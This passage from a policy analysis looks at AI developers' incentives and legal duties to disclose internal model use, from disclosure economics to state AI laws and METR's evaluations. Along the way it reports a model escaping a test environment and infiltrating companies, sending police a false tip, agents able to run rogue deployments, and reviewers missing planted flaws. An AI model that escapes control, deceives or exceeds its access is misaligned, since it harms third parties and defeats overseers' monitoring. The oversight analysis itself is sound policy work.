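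The FTC's inquiry was already under way when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, so the disclosure did not start it (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). An agency spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the subpoenas were part of a probe launched that summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later disclosures may well have influenced what the agency asked for. After the break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own models and found that Claude had escaped a test environment and infiltrated three companies (Zimmermann, 2026, *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*). Testing takes place inside the company, so these events are close to internal use, but they caused alarm because the agents got into other people's systems.

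On October 26, the day Anthropic pitched its shares to investors, the FTC demanded that the company's executives testify in its inquiry. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency also plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations. If those organisations include outside evaluators, a developer cannot count on a confidentiality agreement to keep its material from the FTC.

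The clearest link between a disclosure and a government reaction comes from October, when Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents in which Claude had misused government websites. In one, described in Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*, Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. The White House's AI task force criticized only Anthropic, calling its use of government systems "fraudulent," but announced that all developers must report and fix incidents immediately.

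These actions began with incidents, alarming forecasts, marketing claims and public pledges. None is known to have begun with a company reporting its models' autonomy or its rate of human review. That is only weak reassurance, because developers have published most such figures within the past year and litigation is slow. Charnock and colleagues are right that these disclosures can attract scrutiny, but in 2026 developers attracted far more in other ways.

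### The price of silence

Silence did not keep bad news out of court. In late September, the news outlet Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of possible incidents, including some the public had not heard about. Walker notes that two days later, Florida's attorney general cited this report when asking a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI.

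Economists have shown that silence can hurt a company even without a leak. Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, analyze sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers. The same reasoning applies to oversight. In a simple example, many developers have oversight quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each knows its own score and can prove it free of charge. Outsiders value a developer at its score if it discloses, and at the average score of the silent developers if it does not.

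If every developer stayed silent, outsiders would value each of them at 50. Those with scores above 50 would gain by disclosing. The remaining silent developers would then average 25, so those above 25 would disclose too. The average would fall to 12.5, and this would continue until only the worst had nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. Developers would disclose even without a legal requirement, because outsiders treat silence as bad news and each developer wants to avoid being grouped with those that score lower.

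Robert Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, showed that unravelling stops early when disclosure is costly. Suppose disclosure costs a developer 15 points through bad press, legal exposure and lost secrets. The developer that is indifferent between speaking and staying silent has some score *t*, which we can calculate:

- If it discloses, it gets *t* − 15.
- If it stays silent, it gets the average of all scores from 0 to *t*, which is *t*/2.
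- The two are equal when *t* − 15 = *t*/2, so *t* = 30.

Developers below 30 stay silent, and outsiders value them at 15 on average. A developer with a score of 40 discloses because it gets 25 by doing so. One with a score of 28 would get only 13, so it stays silent, even though outsiders then value it at little more than half its real quality. In this example, the threshold is twice the number of points a developer loses by disclosing. If disclosure took away 30 points, everyone below 60 would stay silent, and if it took away 50, nobody would gain by disclosing, however good their oversight.

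Suppose outsiders discover the true scores of half the silent developers. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure is more damaging than voluntary disclosure, so suppose also that it takes 20 points off a developer's score instead of 15. The threshold for disclosing then falls to 20. A developer with that score gets 5 by disclosing. If it stays silent, it has an even chance of getting 10, the average for developers below 20, or 0, its own score minus the 20-point penalty, so it also gets 5 on average.

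If exposure led to the same 15-point loss as disclosure, the threshold would stay at 30 no matter how likely exposure was. In this model, the risk of a leak therefore encourages disclosure only if exposure is worse for the developer than disclosing. The trust experiments suggest that it is, though nobody has measured the difference for AI developers.

Developers may also stay silent when disclosure itself does them no harm. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers a market where some companies have nothing to report and outsiders cannot tell which ones. Suppose that 100 developers have oversight scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that 25 of them, with an average score of 50, have never measured theirs. Of the 75 that have, the 25 with scores below about 33 stay silent, and their average is about 17. Outsiders cannot tell the two silent groups apart, so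 they judge each silent developer by the combined average of about 33. A developer with a lower score therefore does better by staying silent than by disclosing.

### How well the theory fits AI developers

Verrecchia's assumption of costly disclosure clearly fits, but Dye's fits only some facts. Everyone knows that the leading developers use their models internally, so none can plausibly imply that it has no such use to report. But developers have published so few tests of their oversight that one with bad results can still plausibly imply that it doesn't know how well its oversight works. It can do this as long as most of the industry has not measured this either.

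The assumption that a developer can prove its score is a poor fit here, because the published figures mostly measure activity. A developer whose oversight deserves an 80 might publish a tiny review rate and look like a 20. Disclosure would then hurt good developers as well as bad ones, and more of them would stay silent. Tests with planted flaws, run by someone outside the company, would come closer to the proof that Grossman and Milgrom assumed.

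Outsiders may also fail to treat silence as bad news. Schilke and Reimann's participants trusted people who said nothing about AI more than people who disclosed using it, which is the opposite of what unravelling requires. They had no particular reason to expect a statement. The same is probably true of most of the public when it comes to internal AI use, but regulators, large customers and investors know what to ask for and can notice when a company declines to answer. When one company discloses, outsiders also learn what to ask the others. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on human review, so a competitor that publishes none is easier to single out.

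Finally, the example assumes that every developer would lose the same amount by disclosing. But a developer with weak oversight and a history of sweeping safety promises has more to fear from a lawsuit than a careful one that promised little. Voluntary disclosure may therefore come mainly from careful developers, because those with the most worrying practices have the strongest reasons to stay silent.

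## Reports the law requires, protects and punishes

A legal duty to report could make developers disclose what they would rather keep quiet. Three sets of rules cover internal use of AI, but none requires a developer to reveal the figures most likely to embarrass it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The third is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act.

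The New York law closely resembles California's because the governor insisted on changes. She signed the original act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

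### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using over 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and explain how the company reviews those risks before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that neither state defines "extensively", so developers decide when internal use is heavy enough to need a review.

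Every three months, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the summaries go to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which must approve any other schedule.

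Both states set a high bar for catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight";
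- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A concerning use can easily fall below this threshold. Suppose a developer's agents rewrite training code for four days at a time, and experts read 2% of the changes. If the company concludes that this creates no material risk of a disaster on that scale, its summary could give that conclusion and a few reasons. Neither state requires the company to mention how long the agents work or what share of the changes experts read.

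When a developer deploys a model, both states also require it to publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. But they define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company doesn't trigger this report. If developers start reserving their strongest models for internal use, the public will learn least about those models.

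Kwon and Casper describe a similar weakness in Europe. The AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for those built and used solely for scientific research. The code requires a detailed report on a model when the company puts it on the market. For a model used only internally, the main document is a high-level safety framework. Developers must reassess the risks when a model's capabilities change materially, but they decide which changes are material.

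The rules on incidents also leave out much of what goes wrong inside a developer. California and New York define four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three require actual harm, such as a death, injury or catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

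The Hugging Face break-in did not meet California's definition, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. In August, it asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors.

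The table compares the main requirements.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports on internal use | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| How often | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | No separate internal-use report; developers update their framework and model reports |
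| What the developer publishes | Its framework, and a report on each model it releases | Its framework, and a report on each model it releases | Summaries, where these help to manage the risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
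| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's deadline is also stricter about when the countdown starts. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it knows enough to reasonably believe one has, so it can't gain time by delaying its conclusion.

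The American fines are small for companies this large. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer above the $500 million threshold, and a $3 million fine is at most 0.6%. The bad press from a finding that a company broke a safety law would probably hurt it more.

Delaney and colleagues designed a single internal-use report that would satisfy all three sets of rules. A developer would write one whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that this use was safe. The report covers means, motive and opportunity, both for a model that misbehaves and for an employee who misuses it. Autonomy and oversight mainly affect opportunity, since a model that works unwatched has more chances to do harm. Regulators would therefore learn much more about concerning uses from this report than from the minimum summary, but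 no state requires developers to use the format.

### Who can read the reports

Developers can tell state officials about internal use without telling the public. Both states exempt internal-use summaries and incident reports from public-records laws. California also limits access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. When developers must publish, they may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why.

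The exemptions protect developers only against records requests, so a candid summary sent to California officials stays out of the press for now but could still be used in court. Neither state bars a plaintiff from seeking the company's own copy of a report through discovery, or the attorney general from using a report as evidence.

New York also makes it easier for a report to reach the attorney general, who can sue the company for penalties. Its office may share internal-use summaries and incident reports with other parts of government, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. The California provision that lets officials pass on incident reports does not mention internal-use summaries. If a developer describes a weakly supervised use to New York, the attorney general may therefore read about it.

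New York's confidentiality clause protects internal-use assessments made under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error left over from copying California's text, and a court would probably read the clause as the legislature intended. Until one does, a journalist could argue that the clause doesn't cover the summaries.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, except with anyone accused, which makes it harder for executives to claim that nobody told them. Kwon and Casper note that the RAISE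 Act has no such protections, so a developer that stays silent is at greater risk in California.

California must publish anonymised, aggregate information about critical safety incidents every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Neither state has to publish anything from the internal-use summaries, though New York's office may include any information it considers relevant to safety. The public may therefore never learn whether the summaries contain warnings or reassuring boilerplate.

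### How a published promise becomes binding

Both states prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

A sincere mistake is therefore not always a defence. Suppose a chief executive announces that experts review every change to the training pipeline to prevent a catastrophe. She believes this, but nobody has checked, and the true share is 5%. Despite her good faith, a court could find it unreasonable to make such a precise claim without evidence. This gives developers a reason to check their practices before describing them. But they can also avoid the problem by saying only that they take oversight seriously,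 so the risk of liability does not give them a reason to disclose their practices.

The duty to follow a published framework is stricter. The states let a company choose most of its precautions, but once it has published them, the attorney general can seek a fine for any failure to follow them. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework can still be fined, although the size of the fine depends on how severe the violation was.

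An early dispute about this duty concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

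OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's reply has two weak points. First, OpenAI wrote the framework, and the Midas Project argued that the company should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Second, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's reading of the framework may still be correct, so these points don't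 prove that it broke the law. California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty over the release is publicly known.

The dispute also shows how a disclosure about internal use could create legal trouble, even if it mentions no accident or broken rule. OpenAI's defence depended on how long the model could work alone, one of the facts Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose. If a developer had reported that its staff left a model running productively for days, a watchdog could cite that report to challenge a claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

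In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of further violations. OpenAI had published a new framework in May to meet its legal obligations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The company would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

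OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach, and the new one as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. According to the Midas Project, however, the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have departed from its framework, and if it did, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results when it released the models.

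Both complaints hold OpenAI to commitments it wrote itself. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Holding developers to their own commitments makes precise promises risky. A developer that promises expert review of every change to its training pipeline can break the law by reviewing 99% of them, while one that promises "appropriate" review has plenty of leeway whatever share it reviews. New York requires slightly more precision than California, since its frameworks must describe "in detail" how a company handles each risk, while California's need only describe how the company approaches it.

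States are not limited to these penalties. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under unfair competition and nuisance law. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. A company can therefore face a lawsuit over its safety claims even when the incident falls outside SB 53's reporting rules.

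### No discount for reporting early

None of these laws guarantees a lower penalty to a developer that reports a concerning use early. California and New York base fines on the severity of the violation. An attorney general might well treat a problem as less severe if the company promptly reported and fixed it, but nothing requires this. Europe's AI Act requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of a breach and any commitments made under the code, but it does not provide for lower fines when model developers report early.

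Often there would be no penalty to reduce, because letting a model work alone for days is not illegal in itself. Difficulty arises when an internal use conflicts with a company's promise. Suppose a California developer's framework commits it to expert review of every change to the training pipeline, and an internal check finds that experts reviewed only 60%. The company fixes the problem, then must decide whether to tell the state about the past breach.

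For simplicity, assume that the attorney general would seek the full $1 million for any violation she learned about, and that she has a 10% chance of discovering this one without the company's help. The expected fine is then:

- $1 million if the company reports the breach;
- 10% × $1 million = $100,000 if it stays silent.

With a 10% chance of discovery, reporting would be cheaper than staying silent only if it reduced the penalty by more than 90%. In general, if the chance of discovery is *p*, the discount has to exceed 1 − *p*. Whistleblowers raise *p*, and if they raised it to 40%, a discount of just over 60% would be enough.

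The expected fine for staying silent rises if the company also makes a false statement. If it knows about the breach but keeps telling the public that it follows its framework, that could be a second violation, with another $1 million fine. At a 40% chance of discovery, the expected fine for silence would then be 40% × $2 million = $800,000, and a discount of just over 20% would make reporting cheaper.

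The example leaves out bad press and private lawsuits, which would often cost more than the fine. It also assumes a harsh attorney general, and a company that expects leniency would be more willing to report. Even so, these laws give the developer good reasons to find and fix the problem, since a continuing breach can lead to more violations. They give it much less reason to tell anyone.

### Proposals to change the incentive

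Most proposals would require companies to disclose more without making disclosure safer for them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) proposed that developers share safety-critical information with government, industry and civil society. Later proposals have focused on the use of AI to build new models. A framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to disclose this use so that Washington can examine it more closely (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, October 2026).

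Pistillo and colleagues want a federal agency, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set a minimum standard. A task force would quickly write a first version, focused on how far companies have handed review and decision-making to AI agents. Companies would either report directly to the government, use the reports that state and federal laws already require or may later require, or do both.

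A common standard would reduce the reputational risk of honest reporting. If only one developer discloses that experts review 1% of its models' changes, the headline will be about that developer, but it won't stand out if four others disclose similar figures on the same day. A mandate would also cover the companies with the worst figures. It would not stop a regulator or plaintiff from using the figures against any of the five.

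Federal bills have taken a similar approach. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that two Democratic and two Republican senators were introducing a bill that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The FTC already investigates deceptive marketing, so the same agency would enforce disclosure and look for false claims, which could make developers' lawyers cautious.

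An earlier federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would let regulators demand a company's code, training data and model weights. But Kwon and Casper found that its penalties would apply only once a company released a system to outsiders. A developer could use a dangerous model internally for years without facing those penalties.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 instead proposed a liability shield for developers that publish reports. This is a form of safe harbour, a legal rule that reduces or removes penalties for those who meet set conditions. Unlike the disclosure mandates, the shield addresses the fear that a candid report will become evidence in a lawsuit.

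The obvious objection is that such a shield rewards developers for disclosing a danger even if they do nothing to reduce it. If publication alone earned the shield, a developer could report that its agents work for days with little review, and then change nothing. If an agent later escaped and disabled a hospital's network, the hospital would have to bear its own losses, even though the developer had known about the danger and disclosed it. The developer might even invest less in oversight, because it would no longer have to pay for the accidents that better oversight would prevent.

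Supporters can reply that a legislature could set stricter conditions, reserving the shield for companies that report a problem within a fixed time, describe it accurately and fix it before it causes harm. It could also reduce only the fines owed to the state and leave victims free to sue for compensation, so the hospital would still be paid. A safe harbour on these terms would reward a developer for finding and correcting a concerning use, which is the behaviour Charnock and colleagues hope for.

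The narrower version is clearly better, but it would be less reassuring to a developer mainly worried about private lawsuits. It would also require someone to judge whether the fix had worked. Kwon and Casper found that neither California nor New York can independently verify what developers report, and that both receive risk summaries instead of the underlying test data. Without outside testing, a regulator would have to rely on the company's own claim that it had qualified for the discount.

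## What a high-level summary hides and what exposure remains

Charnock and colleagues expect high-level summaries to limit the damage to a developer's public reputation, but not to reassure regulators or trusted third parties who see the specifics. Even with the public, a summary works only while the specifics stay private and readers can't infer them.

### One use at three levels of detail

Suppose a developer has 40 AI agents editing the code that filters its training data. They work from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. with nobody directing them. In September they merge 12,000 changes, and engineers read 240 of them, or 2%.

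The public summary could cover this in two sentences:

> Our models help maintain our training code. Automated systems check their changes, and engineers review those that need closer attention.

A reader can infer from the summary that models work on the training code and that people look at some of the results, but can't tell whether engineers read 2% of the changes or 98%. "Help maintain" suggests that a person is in charge, so few readers would guess that the agents work alone all night.

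A redacted report would be more informative:

> Agents change code in (part of the training pipeline removed) overnight without human direction. In September they merged (number removed) changes. An automated reviewer checks changes before they merge, and engineers read about 2% of them. The reviewer was offline for part of one night.

This reader knows the two most embarrassing facts and roughly what is missing. But the reader can't tell whether the number of unread changes is closer to 49 (98% of 50) or 11,760 (98% of 12,000). The reader also can't tell whether the agents edit chart labels or code that could corrupt the next model.

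A regulator would get the full account:

> From 7 p.m. to 7 a.m., 40 agents edit the code that filters training data. In September they merged 12,000 changes, of which the automated reviewer flagged 600. Engineers read 240 of these, and the other 360 merged unread. On September 14 the reviewer was offline for five hours, and 150 changes merged unchecked. Staff noticed four days later and ran the checks. In an August test, the reviewer caught 70 of 100 planted flaws.

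The regulator can now estimate how well the oversight works. Of ten flaws like the planted ones, the automated reviewer would flag about seven. Engineers read 40% of flagged changes, so if they choose at random, they would see about three of those seven. Even if they recognised every flaw they saw, about seven of the ten would reach the training code.

The regulator still doesn't know whether real flaws would resemble the planted ones, or whether the developer left out another outage. To find out, it would need the records or an evaluator who has seen them.

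### Ways to withhold detail

Developers can hold information back in several ways, which differ in what readers can tell about the missing part.

| Form | What the developer does | The overnight agents in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Replaces specifics with a general description | "Engineers review those that need closer attention" |
| Redacting | Removes passages from a finished document and marks the gaps | "In September they merged (number removed) changes" |
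| Delaying | Publishes the specifics later | The September account comes out in March |
| Normalising | Replaces raw figures with a share or a comparison | "Engineers read about 2%" |

Redaction is usually the most honest of these because readers can see that something is missing, and a trusted third party can check whether the developer had good reason to remove it. In a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope. A summary doesn't mark what it leaves out, so to check it, an evaluator would have to compare it with everything relevant that the company knows.

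Delayed disclosure suits information that soon loses its commercial value. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers tell auditors immediately how an internal model relates to the released ones, and tell the public a little later. Delaying disclosure of a concerning use would also give the developer time to fix the problem. However, Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that when a model helps build its successor, oversight has to happen during the delay or not at all.

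Normalised figures keep raw numbers from rivals, but the developer chooses the comparison. If engineers read 120 of the 3,000 changes that the agents merged in June and 240 of 12,000 in September, the developer could truthfully announce that human review had doubled, although the share they read had fallen from 4% to 2%.

### When the specifics come out

A regulator with the full account will probably ask why 360 flagged changes were merged unread, however the public summary is worded. Charnock and colleagues are therefore right that a summary cannot protect a developer from a regulator who knows the details. The summary may even make matters worse, because the regulator can compare it with the full account.

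Others can make the same comparison if the details get out. An engineer who remembers the September outage could tell a journalist or the state, and a court or the FTC could compel the company to hand over its records. Companies also reveal gaps themselves, as OpenAI did when it acknowledged more agent incidents than it had published.

Evaluators take precautions to avoid leaking information. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, which limits how many of its staff know a secret. This guards against careless conversation, but it would not protect the information from a subpoena.

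Once the full account is public, the summary becomes a problem for the developer, who said in it that engineers review the changes "that need closer attention". The engineers skipped 360 of the 600 changes that the automated reviewer flagged. The developer could reply, perhaps correctly, that staff had picked out the 240 most serious, but it would still be defending a sentence it wrote to reassure people.

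Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a published report creates a record that regulators can later check against the facts. Such checks work much better for precise claims than for vague ones. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, complains that AI companies' safety claims are too general to verify or disprove.

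Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an example of a summary that was accurate but left out something important. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above two.

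The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty. METR, which had read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. The main point of Brinsa's article was the gap between the two versions, so the omission drew criticism that the estimate alone might not have.

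Anthropic had tried to catch such gaps before publication. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave Claude access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, then asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted what the company knew, or redacted too much. Claude took 24 minutes and began by pointing out its own conflict of interest. Any developer could run this kind of check cheaply, but outsiders have no more reason to trust the result than to trust the report.

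### What a summary is worth to a careful developer

A developer with good oversight may still have details it should not publish, such as exactly how its monitoring works. A summary is then better than silence, but it has a hidden drawback, which the earlier scoring example can illustrate.

Suppose a careful developer's oversight deserves a score of 80 and a careless one's deserves 20, and both publish the same two-sentence summary. Outsiders can't tell the two apart, so they value each at 50. The careful developer loses 30 points by staying general. It should publish the specifics unless it would lose more than 30 points from the resulting loss of secrets, bad press and legal trouble. The harm could easily be that great if the specifics would expose its defences. The careless developer gains 30 points from the summary whether or not it has any secrets to protect.

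The careful developer can show some of how it differs from a careless one by adding one sentence to its summary. It could report that an outside evaluator planted 100 flaws in its agents' work and that its monitors and staff caught 95. That sentence reveals almost nothing about how the monitoring works, and a careless developer could not truthfully write it.

Voluntary reports under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme, had the comparison problem on a larger scale. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some covered the whole organisation, while others mixed company policy with details of particular models. The open-ended questions let very different organisations take part but made their answers hard to compare.

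Bogen and colleagues did find some value in general reports. Readers can see which risks an organisation prioritises, and companies can learn from one another's methods. Preparing a report may also push an organisation with immature processes to improve them. This supports early identification, since a developer has to find out what its agents do at night before it can summarise it. But Bogen and colleagues doubt that public reporting alone can ensure thorough risk management, partly because public accounts usually contain less detail than internal ones.

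### METR's pilot with four companies

In early 2026, METR tried a way to give the public more than a summary without publishing everything. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told METR how their staff used and monitored AI. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16.

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each of four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could use, and METR wrote one public report on all four.

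The companies had no veto over that report, although some earlier agreements had required a company's approval before METR could publish. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR's unflattering conclusion was that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust.

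Other terms favoured the companies, as METR acknowledged. A company could leave without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved the use of any of its non-public information. Readers who see four names therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and then left. If companies tend to leave when the findings look bad, the published findings will understate the risk. For example, if six companies had risk scores of 1 to 6, where 6 is the worst, and the two worst left, the average would fall from 3.5 to 2.5 without any company becoming safer.

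METR also let companies redact or anonymise their information, and noted this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were left out without a note. METR stated that, apart from the exceptions it marked, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers have to take its word for that, but this assurance is far more useful than a summary with no outside check.

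METR's dependence on good relations with the companies also affected the text. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A careful author might cut such claims anyway, but the worry is that METR had a reason to be stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, and readers can't see what it cut.

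These terms are attractive to a company with a concerning use. An awkward fact will do the company much less harm in a joint report, which may not name it, than in its own system card. The public learns that the problem exists in the industry but may not learn which company has it.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR credits the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access for the pilot's conclusion, which did not need the caveats of earlier projects. Individual system cards had not produced such a conclusion. METR also favours assessing whole companies at regular intervals rather than single models at release. This suits internal use, which can change a great deal between releases.

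### When the most useful evidence is secret

METR later assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and that assessment left readers with much less to examine. Brinsa reports that from August 12 to October 29, METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and time with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

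Pistillo and colleagues call this the most extensive independent assessment to date, but object that "most of the decisive evidence was redacted". METR did write that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. But "decisive" is too strong, because METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Pistillo and colleagues also omit that METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

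They also complain that a planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped from the assessment midway. This is a more serious limit than a redaction. An independent evaluator has still seen redacted evidence and can take it into account, but nobody outside the company learns anything from a check that doesn't take place.

The two METR projects probably differed so much because of their subjects. The pilot was about whether companies could keep control of their agents, which a company can discuss in general terms without helping its rivals much. The autumn assessment was about how fast Anthropic's research was going and why, which is what rivals want to know. Figures on autonomy and human review are closer to the pilot's subject, so developers should find it easier to let evaluators publish them.

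The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the redactions as a sign that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish, and he endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR described the evidence as open to interpretation, which only partly supports his reading. Still, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and was willing to accept the redactions if it could not have happened without them. His response suggests that visible redactions can raise suspicion about the facts without destroying goodwill towards the company.

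On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White (2026) accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a copy in confidence by December 11 and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety.

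Byrne's second request is harder to refuse because a confidential copy would not go to other developers. Every additional reader still makes a leak more likely, though. Anthropic is now under pressure over a document that Parliament knows about only because the company gave an evaluator access and allowed it to disclose the redactions. A company that had published a vague summary and invited no evaluator would have no such document for a committee to demand.

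### Whether confidentiality brings candour

Charnock and colleagues argue that a promise of confidentiality makes developers less averse to scrutiny and makes reviews more open. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a similar case from the developer's side. Some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

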